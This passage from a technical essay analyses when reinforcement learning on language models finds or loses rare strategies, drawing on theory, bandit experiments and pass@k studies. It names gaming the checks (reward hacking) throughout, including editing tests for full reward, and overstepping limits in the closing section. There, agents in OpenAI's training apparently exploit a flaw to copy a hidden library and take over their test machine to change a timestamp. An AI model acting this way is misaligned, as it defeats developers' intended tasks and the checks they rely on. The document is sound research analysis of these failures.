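An optimal response never loses probability under this rule, because no other response has a larger multiplier. With $\eta = 1$, reaching a shortfall of 0.01 takes at most 180 rounds starting from a coverage of 6, and at most 1,382 rounds starting from a coverage of a million.

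Real training only approximates each round's optimum, and the errors could accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that if every round ends close enough to its target, the final policy keeps almost the same guarantee. On most prompts, every policy along the way also produces optimal responses at least half as often as the base model did.

They then show that an actual algorithm can get close enough using only sampled responses. The algorithm is a version of PPO without its usual clipping, which limits how much a response can influence an update. In each round it draws a batch from the latest policy, takes many gradient steps on that batch, and resets the reference. It comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward with probability at least $1-\delta$, and, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it needs

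$$\frac{\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}B^3}{\varepsilon^3} \;\text{ gradient steps and }\; \frac{\mathcal{C}_{\text{base}}B^3\,(d + \log(1/\delta))}{\varepsilon^3} \;\text{ samples}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $B$ limits the size of the features and the reward weights. Similar guarantees hold for simplified versions of the method behind the Kimi language models and of an algorithm called REBEL. For PPO with clipping, the general guarantee covers only the number of samples and assumes that something else solves the optimization in each round.

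These results strengthen the finite-run claim for plain policy gradient, since a run can lose even a response that the base model gave one time in six. If a behavior is missing after training, that is therefore weak evidence that the base model couldn't produce it or that it would have earned a low reward.

But resets can remove the protection, as can a switch to NPG. The amount of training guaranteed to be enough then grows in proportion to coverage. A strategy that the base model produces once in a thousand attempts may therefore be feasible to learn, but for a one-in-a-billion strategy that amount is still at least a billion times another large number. Huang and colleagues find resets in the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, in the Kimi models and in ProRL, a recipe for unusually long training runs. But common practice doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because many developers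 take only one to four gradient steps per round and some omit the penalty.

If an honest solution and an edit to the tests both earn the maximum reward, each counts toward coverage. Exact resets and exact NPG both keep the ratio of the two responses' probabilities the same as in the base model.

### The distance from softmax-linear policies to language models

The guarantees for complete algorithms assume a softmax-linear policy, which is the log-linear policy from above applied to prompts and whole responses. Its features come from the base model and stay fixed during training, whereas reinforcement learning on a language model usually also changes the weights that compute the features.

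The assumption about rewards is even stronger. The reward must be an exact weighted sum of the same features, so the rewards of $d$ responses with independent features would determine the reward of every other response to every prompt. The assumption also ensures that multiplying a policy's probabilities by $e^{\eta r}$ always yields another policy in the class, so unreachable optima and misleading rankings don't arise. In Mei and colleagues' three-action example, the rewards are exact weighted sums, and exact resets would find the best action even though plain policy gradient doesn't.

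Language models also generate responses one token at a time. Small changes in each token's probability multiply over thousands of tokens, so the probability of a whole response can change by an enormous factor in one round. The proof for unclipped PPO requires these factors to stay within fixed limits. The theory covers only a single response to a single prompt, not tasks in which a model acts, observes the result and acts again.

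The theorem about approximate rounds doesn't need the linear assumption. It holds for any kind of policy that stays close enough to its targets. For neural networks, there is no proof that gradient steps achieve the required accuracy, which is high. With a coverage of 6, $\eta = 1$ and a shortfall of 0.01, each round must end within a KL divergence of about six billionths of its target.

The collapse theorem has the opposite limitation, because its example is a table in which responses share no parameters. Huang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in more complicated training. Shared features could lessen the problem or worsen it. If the best response resembles the runner-up, rewarding the runner-up will also raise the best response's probability, as rewarding A raised C's. If the best response resembles the worthless ones, it will disappear even sooner.

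## Experiments in bandits and small environments

A proof that some runs end on a poor policy seldom shows how likely that is. Researchers can measure how often it happens in problems small enough for them to compute the best policy and see how far each run falls short of it.

### How the baseline decides which arm wins

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, ran sampled NPG with a step size of 0.025 on a bandit whose three arms have fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting logits give the best arm a probability of about 0.6 percent, the second-best 12 percent and the worst 88 percent.

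Chung and colleagues tested whether a baseline affects learning other than by changing the variance of the updates. This variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so moving the baseline up or down by the same amount from its minimum-variance value gives equally noisy updates. They moved it by one half in each direction and ran each version 15 times. Many runs with the lower baseline ended on the arm with reward 0.7, while every run with the higher one reached the best arm. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed to reach the best arm. Using the policy's average reward as the baseline worked every time, but slowly. A repeat with 40 runs per baseline gave the same pattern. When the initial policy was uniform, only the lowest baseline still produced failures.

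They report failure rates for a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and a fixed baseline of −1. Subtracting the baseline turns the rewards into 2 and 1, as in the earlier example of NPG locking in a worse arm. Over three increasing step sizes, the share of 100 runs that settled on the worse arm within 200 steps rose from 5 to 14 to 22 percent.

Chung and colleagues also prove that the minimum-variance baseline can fail in the three-armed bandit. Suppose the policy nearly always chooses the 0.7 arm and the other two arms are equally rare. NPG divides by an arm's probability, so almost all the variance comes from the two rare arms, and the minimum-variance baseline lies about midway between their rewards, at 0.5. Since 0.7 is above this baseline, each draw of the 0.7 arm raises that arm's logit by 0.005. The other arms lose half a percent of their probability each time, but their ratio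 stays the same, so the baseline doesn't move and the increases never shrink. If the two rare arms start with a combined probability of 0.001, the chance that the policy never draws either of them again is about 82 percent. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 guarantees convergence to the best arm, even though it can have a higher variance.

For two arms, the convergence guarantee depends on how far the baseline is from its minimum-variance value. If it is less than 1 away, the policy converges to the better arm. If it is more than 1 below that value, the policy can stay on the worse arm forever. If it is 1 or more above it, the policy repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to always choosing the better arm, but the proof doesn't show that it stays there.

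Chung and colleagues blame the failures on the policy choosing its own training data. They prove that NPG converges with any bounded baseline if a separate policy does the sampling, the update corrects for the difference between the two policies, and the lowest probability of sampling any arm shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$. The first premise of the sampled-behavior argument does not hold in this setup.

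Plain policy gradient can't get stuck permanently in the two-armed problem, whatever the baseline. But on the three-armed bandit, with 40 runs per baseline, a uniform initial policy and a step size of 0.5, some runs with the low baseline hadn't reached the best arm by the end. When the best arm's initial probability was 2.4 percent, a few runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed to reach it.

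The baseline's effect is less consistent in tasks with many steps, and a baseline that preserves exploration doesn't always help. Chung and colleagues built a 10-by-10 grid divided into four rooms. The two rooms next to the start contain goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the farthest room contains a goal worth 1. Over 50 runs of NPG, lower baselines made the policy nearly deterministic sooner, and the lowest left it unable to reach any goal within the time limit. Higher baselines led to higher returns, but the policies stayed too random to match the best return. With plain policy gradient, a fixed shift in the baseline, up or down, made little difference. When they scaled the shift to the size of the updates, the higher baseline kept the policy more random and lowered its return.

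These runs also had an advantage that real training lacks. Chung and colleagues computed the exact long-run value of each sampled action from a full model of the grid, so a step toward the far room received credit for the far goal even if the episode never reached it.

### Step sizes that end exploration early

*The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes* (Jordan, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) studies how the step size affects a policy's entropy, or randomness, in a square two-dimensional world with two goals and nine possible moves. The near goal gives a reward of 1, and the far goal, about twice as far away, gives 10. Each step subtracts 0.01, so a policy that always heads for the near goal earns less than a tenth of the best return.

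The experiment used REINFORCE with 800 random step sizes between $10^{-8}$ and $10^4$ and 50 episodes per update. A run ended in success when its average return was reliably above a threshold close to the optimum. Otherwise, it counted as a failure after 2,000 updates (100,000 episodes).

Runs with steps smaller than the best size usually succeeded eventually, but the time they needed grew quickly as the steps shrank. Runs with larger steps also took longer and often failed. The best step size was close to the range where runs became unreliable, so a developer who tunes for speed will end up near that range.

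A large step can overshoot and make the policy worse. Jordan and colleagues found such drops in performance in both successful and failed runs, so overshooting alone doesn't explain why some runs failed. The failed runs had leveled off at a low return with very little entropy. Larger steps reduced entropy faster, and a run whose entropy fell quickly usually succeeded only if it had already favored the far goal. In the batch they examine most closely, two stuck runs escaped late and the rest were still stuck at the training cap, so the experiment gives only a minimum for how long a policy stays stuck.

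The evidence that losing entropy causes the failures is good but incomplete. Some neural network policies failed even with small steps, especially when they chose movements from a continuous range, and Jordan and colleagues can only speculate about why. In the two-goal world, PPO's performance also dropped sharply once the step size grew too large. Jordan and colleagues then trained PPO to control a simulated four-legged robot, with 20 runs of 100 million time steps at each step size. Above the best step size, returns fell and the policy's actions became less varied, until very large steps apparently made training diverge.

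These experiments are also evidence against a common safeguard, choosing step sizes so that every update improves the policy. Committing fully to the near goal is better than wandering, so the safeguard allows it, but the policy then gets stuck there.

### What an entropy bonus changes

*Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients* (Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst, 2024) separates the effect of entropy bonuses on the objective from their effect on the gradient estimates.

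The effect on the objective can be seen in a simulated car that starts at rest on the higher of two valley floors and earns more reward the lower it sits. To reach the lower floor, it must cross a peak. The policy has two parameters, which set how hard it steers toward the lower floor and how much noise it adds. Without a bonus, the return has a second, lower maximum that can trap gradient ascent. Adding a bonus for visiting varied positions, with a weight of 0.1, removed this trap, and the policy that maximized the return plus the bonus had a return within 1 of the true optimum. A weight of 1 also removed the trap, but the new optimum fell outside that margin. Bolland and colleagues connect this tradeoff to a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues, which they take to mean that no bonus can reshape the objective and still guarantee the same optimal policy in every environment.

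The experiment on the effect on gradient estimates uses a corridor of 15 tiles with a reward of 100 at the far end. The policy tries to move right with the same probability $\theta$ on every tile, and each attempted move succeeds only 30 percent of the time. The return has a single peak at $\theta = 1$, so there is no other local maximum where exact gradient ascent could get stuck. But each update uses only eight episodes of 100 steps, and the estimated gradient is exactly zero unless at least one episode reaches the end.

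The chance that any of the eight attempts succeeds is less than one in a million with $\theta = 0.2$ and about 13 percent with $\theta = 0.5$. An entropy bonus pushes a small $\theta$ toward 0.5, where the reward starts to appear in the samples. Bolland and colleagues found that bonuses for varied actions and for varied positions each made a sampled update more likely to point in the right direction.

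They also define policies that merely look optimal. Such a policy earns the highest reward possible within a set of states and actions that covers nearly everything it samples, but larger rewards exist outside that set. In the corridor, a policy that mostly moves left fits the definition because every action it usually samples earns zero.

In larger mazes with neural network policies, the results depended on the maze and the reward. When each move was penalized, training without a bonus did best in two mazes, but in others it often ended with a policy that stood still. When the only reward was at the target, training worked without a bonus in most mazes, but in two, only the bonus for varied positions produced a good policy. With five runs per setting, these experiments show that each outcome can happen but give little evidence of how often.

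### Stopping before the true reward falls

In the experiments above, a higher reward always meant a better result. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures what happens when the training reward is only a proxy for what the designer wants. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues generated small grids, trees and random decision problems with two to five actions per state, drew a true reward at random, and built proxies by mixing it with a second random reward. They then used a full model of each problem to compute policies ranging from completely random behavior to the best policy for the proxy.

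In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization of the proxy continued. This percentage depends on how the rewards were generated, so it isn't an estimate of how often this happens with real reward functions.

The explanation is geometric. Each policy can be represented by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it. If the directions of the proxy and true rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, moving from the interior in the proxy's direction increases both rewards. When the path reaches a face, it must follow the surface, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

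Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to decide when to stop training. Their rule requires an upper limit $\phi$ on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behavior falls below $\sin\phi$ times its maximum, which is half the maximum when $\phi$ is 30 degrees. If training continued past this point, at least one true reward allowed by the limit would start to fall.

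The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost a lot of true reward. The table gives the share lost compared with full optimization of the proxy, averaged over two ways of controlling how strongly the policy optimizes.

| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random decision problems | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 21% | 9% |
| Grids with random rewards | 30% | 21% |
| Grids with a cost-free path | 41% | 37% |
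| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 43% |

The losses are large because the rule guards against every true reward within the angle, including many that would have kept rising. Stopping early did increase the reward in some cases. If the assumed angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the worst case can be as bad as with no rule.

This gives a reason to value incomplete training even when it doesn't leave rare strategies undiscovered. These policies were produced with complete knowledge of every action, and stopping early still sometimes gave a better result. But a developer who stops for convenience, or because the budget runs out, has no particular reason to expect that to be the right point.

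### Rare strategies in a large behavior space

The experiments partly support the finite-run claim. Policies can stop exploring while a much better option is available, and 100,000 episodes may be too few for them to recover. But most of the options they stop sampling were easy to sample at the start. Even the best arm in Chung and colleagues' lopsided bandit would appear about once in 170 draws under the initial policy.

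Even with only two actions, a strategy can be rare if it takes many steps, as in the corridor. Randomness is a practical remedy there, because a policy that moves left and right equally often reaches the reward in about one batch out of eight. But spreading probability evenly over $10^{500}$ possible responses would make each one, including the sensible ones, almost impossible to sample. Chung and colleagues' guarantee for a separate sampling policy has the same limitation. With $K$ actions, the least likely one has a probability of at most $1/K$, so their bound isn't useful until the number of steps is well above $K^2$, which is 81 for nine actions and $10^{1000}$ for $10^{500}$ responses.

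Results from small environments therefore don't show whether training a language model will find a strategy that starts with a probability of one in a billion. Parameter sharing can make a response more or less likely even when it isn't sampled, and small environments have little of it. A tabular bandit has none, and the network in the two-goal world can generalize only over position. Jordan and colleagues also knew that the far goal existed because they had put it there. When a language model's reward levels off, its developers usually have no list of the strategies it has missed.

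## Experiments on how far language models move during reinforcement learning

Even without a list of possible strategies, researchers can give a base model hundreds of attempts at a problem and see whether any succeed. If they repeat the test after reinforcement learning, they can tell whether training found solutions that the base model almost never produced or only made more common the ones it already produced regularly. Most of these experiments use mathematics and programming problems because a program can check the answers.

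### What pass@k measures

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If each response to a problem is correct with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and researchers average this over a set of problems. To reduce noise, they draw $n \ge k$ responses to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of $k$ responses that contain at least one correct response:

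$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

| Chance that one response is correct | pass@1 | pass@256 | pass@4096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 92% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 23% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 2.5% | 34% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.4% |

Pass@1 is average accuracy, which training tries to maximize. When $k$ is large, a problem counts almost fully toward pass@k once the model's chance $p$ of solving it in one attempt is well above $1/k$, so pass@k roughly measures the share of problems the model can solve within $k$ attempts.

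Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large $k$. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10 percent of the time and another 1 percent, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5 to 45 percent, but pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 percent. The base model has the higher average pass@k from $k = 18$ onward.

If a model fails a problem 256 times, a success rate above about 1.2 percent is unlikely, but the failures don't prove that the model can't solve it. Pass@256 therefore can't distinguish a solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts from one that appears once in a billion, and that difference matters a great deal to the finite-run claim.

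### Where the base model overtakes the trained one

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and versions of all four that other developers had trained with GRPO. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The largest number of responses sampled per problem, $k$, was typically 128, 256 or 1,024, depending on the benchmark.

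The trained models did better at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained version solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

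A base model given many attempts might guess the answer to a mathematics problem, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. Programs that pass a set of tests are much harder to produce by guessing, and the programming results followed the same pattern.

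They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, using 2,000 problems for training and 821 for testing.

| Updates | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Test pass@1 | Test pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Each update used 128 problems with eight responses each, so the run sampled each training problem about 230 times. A solution whose probability stayed at one in 1,000 would have had a 79 percent chance of never appearing. Training therefore had little opportunity to reinforce solutions much rarer than those pass@256 could detect.

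The losses at $k = 256$ were small at first and varied between algorithms. In a comparison of six algorithms, Reinforce++ finished slightly above the base model on both the training and test problems. With GRPO, increasing the number of responses per problem from 8 to 32 helped a little at large $k$, while a weak KL penalty made pass@128 much worse. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's didn't close the gap between them.

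Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning can achieve. But a model trained on a stronger model's solutions stayed well above its own base model at every $k$. Those solutions weren't sampled from the model itself, so the first premise of the sampled-behavior argument doesn't hold for that kind of training.

### A longer run and a stricter test

ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the main evidence that reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) describe it as a run of about 2,000 updates and 16,000 GPU-hours on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The training data mixed several kinds of reasoning tasks, and the recipe included a KL penalty, policy resets and measures to prevent entropy collapse. Khatri and colleagues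 credit ProRL with uncovering solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged training expands the range of solvable problems and keeps the trained model ahead of the base model.

Pass@256 kept falling throughout Yue and colleagues' run, so more updates alone don't explain the disagreement. Resets are a plausible reason, because in theory they can keep training from losing a response the base model already gives. The task mix could matter too, because there is more to discover in tasks where the base model starts out weak.

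Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, retested both sides' public models and found two problems with the earlier comparisons. The first is that estimates at neighboring values of $k$ reuse the same responses, so separate error bars can't show that two curves cross. Yang required simultaneous evidence that the trained model was ahead at some $k$ and behind at some larger $k$. Of nine trained models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for multiple tests.

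The crossovers may still be real, because the tests often had little power. With 1,000 problems and 256 responses to each, a test would have had only a 21 percent chance of detecting a loss as small as the one Yang estimated for ProRL.

The other problem is that a response that reaches the token limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, and some of the apparent benefit of training was just learning to finish in time. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, 31 percent of responses from ProRL's starting model ran out of tokens before answering, compared with 2 percent of ProRL's. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, showed no crossover at 8,000 tokens, one that could have been noise at 16,000, and a statistically supported one at 32,000.

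For a cleaner comparison, Yang used 1,060 competition problems, a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 128 responses to each problem.

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Supported crossover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
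| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

ProRL therefore also fell behind its starting model on competition mathematics, somewhere between 12 and 63 attempts. This is consistent with the report that it found new solutions, since a model can learn to solve some problems while losing the ability to solve slightly more. The comparison doesn't cover all the other tasks in ProRL's training mix. The results for the two larger models show that a loss at large $k$ is not inevitable, at least up to 128 attempts.

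Yang also ran controlled experiments on a single base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and measured pass@k up to 4,096 attempts on 3,000 new problems. Four versions of GRPO, with different group sizes or a weak KL penalty, all fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind. A model trained to imitate solutions stayed ahead throughout. These experiments are better evidence than the public models because all the training started from the same model, but they cover only one small model.

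### What happens to solutions that start out rare

An average over many problems can hide opposite changes in problems that began with the same success rate. ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one 105 times and the other not at all. When Yang split the responses in half, both halves showed the same difference, so luck in sampling doesn't explain it.

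Yang then looked at problems that the base model had solved exactly once in 128 to 256 attempts. Their success rates rose by a median factor of two to seven, depending on the model, but this excludes the problems that collapsed, which makes the figure look better. Between 2 and 3 percent of the problems that the base model could solve dropped to zero successes, and these accounted for the entire loss at large $k$. On these problems, the trained models usually finished their reasoning and repeated the same wrong answer. Most remained unsolved even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution from the base model.

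In Yang's model, training both rewards correct responses and sharpens the policy, making likely responses more likely. Whether sharpening helps or hurts depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 10 percent, and sharpening squares every answer's probability and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If 90 wrong answers have 1 percent each, the correct answer rises to 53 percent. If a single wrong answer has the other 90 percent, the correct answer falls to 1.2 percent. The initial success rate alone therefore can't predict the outcome.

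The tabular theory doesn't cover this kind of loss. With rewards of 0 and 1, a small enough exact gradient step on a tabular policy never lowers the overall probability of answering a training problem correctly. But none of the 1,060 competition problems was in DeepScaleR's training set, so training could affect its answers to them only through parameters shared with answers to other problems.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model can learn something new even when its pass@256 falls. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of mathematics problems and followed the test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. Part of the apparent gain could be luck. A model with a one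 in 500 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60 percent chance of failing all 256 attempts, and could then succeed on a second test without having changed.

In one experiment, each update used only problems for which all eight sampled responses had failed, and every response received a reward of −1. Training therefore never reinforced a correct response, yet pass@256 rose above the base model's on two benchmarks.

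This result is consistent with the sampled-behavior argument, because the correct answers didn't gain probability from rewards they would have earned. But a model can get better at producing a response that training never rewards. It is unclear how far this extends to very rare strategies, because a negative update moves probability mainly to alternatives that are already fairly common, as in the tabular example.

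The method that Chen and colleagues developed from this result also gives some weight to problems that the model solves occasionally. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, the change was between zero and 0.4 points. The method may therefore be better at preventing losses than at finding new solutions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly attributes most of its own method's advantage to preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model could sometimes solve.

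GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every response in the group fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the average reward is then zero, so every response has an advantage of zero. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using the reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average as a baseline, so a failed group still changes the policy.

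Cai and colleagues instead trained models on worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they measured how many attempts the model needed for each problem, then trained it on solutions to ten problems that took just over 32 attempts and ten just beyond the limit of 256. Ordinary reinforcement learning followed. Across five models, mean pass@256 finished 9.8 points above the base models, while reinforcement learning without the teacher left it 0.5 points below. A small amount of outside data can evidently help a model find new solutions, but this isn't evidence that reinforcement learning would have found them alone.

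A theoretical paper, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), suggests another reason why the starting model matters. In its example, the model must choose the right operation at each step of a solution. If it does so too rarely at first, a flawed method that sometimes gives the right answer can earn more reward, and training settles on it. The correct operation offers little benefit until the model also performs the other steps well, so a lack of samples is not the only cause.

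These experiments support a limited version of the finite-run claim. Solutions that appear once in a few hundred attempts often become common during training. But standard training has rarely added to the set of problems that a model can solve in hundreds or thousands of attempts. None of these tests can measure solutions with probabilities of one in a million or less.

### Why a flat reward curve doesn't mean an optimal policy

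Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that reward and entropy followed a simple relation during training. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates produced 76 percent of the improvement in performance and 73 percent of the fall in entropy. By update 800, both figures were above 93 percent. The relation was

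$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $R$ is accuracy on test problems, $H$ is the model's average uncertainty about the next token, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted to each model and dataset. As $H$ approaches zero, $R$ approaches $b-a$. When $H$ is 0.1, the remaining improvement is only about $0.105a$. For the Qwen2.5 models, constants fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

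A policy with entropy near zero is nearly deterministic but can still be far from optimal, so $b-a$ is not necessarily the best performance that the model could reach. Cui and colleagues reject the idea that the ceiling is an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning, and note that other models and training data give different entropy patterns.

Entropy falls when training raises the probability of tokens that are already likely and have high advantages, so they restricted updates for a small share of such tokens and reached a higher plateau. According to verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training library they used, this improved average accuracy over GRPO by 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. On AIME 2024, the larger model scored 36.8 percent, compared with 21.8 percent under GRPO. The policy at the lower plateau therefore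 wasn't the best one available to that model.

Khatri and colleagues studied much longer runs, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They fitted the average pass rate on held-out mathematics problems to an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used, $R_0$ is the initial pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half of the total improvement. The exponent $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. With $B = 2$, the model has made 90 percent of its improvement at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99 percent at ten times. In the paper's largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

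The ceiling depended on details unrelated to which answers are correct. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs varied by only about 0.02. Longer responses, larger batches and a larger model also raised it. The ceiling was less sensitive once Khatri and colleagues had combined their best choices, and undoing any one of them usually made little difference. But the arithmetic comparison shows that a run can follow a smooth, predictable curve toward a pass rate well below what the same model could achieve.

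The data may not be enough to locate a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reward usually flattens only in a late stage that most runs never reach. Within the range used for fitting, a formula in which each doubling of computation adds the same amount of reward fits about as well as the S-shaped curve. That formula has no ceiling, although a pass rate can't exceed 1. In mathematics, predictions were reliable up to about twice the computation used for fitting, but they were less reliable in programming and planning.

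Yue and colleagues' training run gives a more direct measure of the distance from an optimal policy. The base model could solve 67.2 percent of the training problems within 256 attempts, so a policy that always gave those solutions would have a pass@1 of at least 67.2 percent. After 450 updates, the trained model's pass@1 on the same problems was 42.5 percent. It was still improving, but a developer who stopped there would have had a policy at least 24.7 percentage points below the optimum.

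A smooth curve is also weak evidence that no better strategy remains. Khatri and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 problems with 16 responses each, or 16,000 responses per test. If a strategy appeared once in a million responses, each test would have about a 1.6 percent chance of including it. The curve would look the same with or without that strategy until training had made it thousands of times more common.

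## What large training runs have sampled and reinforced

A training run samples far more responses than a typical test does, so it has a better chance of sampling a strategy that appears once in a million attempts. DeepSeek published enough detail to estimate that chance for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model it trained on mathematics, programming and logic problems using reinforcement learning without any worked examples.

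### How much behavior one run samples

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each training step used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and training lasted 10,400 steps. The total number of responses was

$$16 \times 32 \times 10{,}400 = 5{,}324{,}800$$

For a run of this size, the formula for a complete miss, $(1-p)^N$, gives the following results.

| Chance that one response shows the behavior | Expected appearances | Chance that the run misses it |
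|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.53 | 59% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.053 | 95% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0053 | 99.5% |

A behavior with a probability of about one in 7.7 million per response has a 50% chance of never being sampled during the run. If the run had 100 times as many responses, the same would be true of a behavior with a probability of about one in 770 million.

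These figures assume that the behavior could appear in response to any question. A solution that fits only one question has far fewer chances to appear. DeepSeek's run went through its training questions about 1.6 times, which implies roughly 208,000 questions with an average of 26 responses each. If each response to a question had a one in 1,000 chance of containing the correct solution, the run had about a 97 percent chance of never sampling it. Editing the tests, however, might work on thousands of programming tasks, and each task gives the policy another chance to try it. Training is therefore more likely to find a general shortcut than an equally improbable solution to one particular problem.

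A shortcut's probability can also differ between questions. The chance that a run samples a rare shortcut depends on its average probability over all the training questions. If a shortcut exists on only 1 percent of questions and has a probability of one in 100,000 there, its average is one in 10 million, and the run would probably not sample it.

The least realistic assumption is that $p$ stays constant. If a one-in-a-million behavior loses half its probability every 1,000 steps because training reinforces other things, the chance of missing it rises from 0.5 to 48 percent. If a one-in-a-billion behavior instead doubles in probability every 1,000 steps, because it shares parameters with behavior that earns rewards, the chance of missing it falls from 99.5 to 37 percent. Both rates are hypothetical, and a developer can't measure the actual rate by sampling until the behavior has appeared.

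A run can also sample a behavior without learning it. DeepSeek used GRPO, which compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same question. If one of 16 responses succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 3.9, and each failure gets about −0.26. If 15 succeed, each success gets only about 0.26. A shortcut that earns the same reward as an honest solution is therefore reinforced most strongly on questions where honest attempts nearly always fail.

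### Unwanted strategies that training found

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designers didn't intend. DeepSeek used fixed rules to check R1-Zero's answers because it had found that scoring responses with neural networks tends to lead to reward hacking in large-scale training. For the later DeepSeek-R1, it used such networks to reward responses that people would prefer, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer might have led to reward hacking. If each step again used 512 responses, the whole stage would have sampled about 870,000. DeepSeek was therefore concerned about strategies common enough to turn up in a fairly short run.

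OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes specific hacks from the company's own training. One task required an agent (a model that uses software tools over many steps) to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent could send inputs to the hidden original and compare the outputs. It exploited a flaw in this setup to reach the original, then submitted an exact copy. The copy earned a positive reward, and training reinforced the behavior.

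In another task, an agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent gained full control of its test machine and changed the time directly. OpenAI says training gave positive rewards in cases like this.

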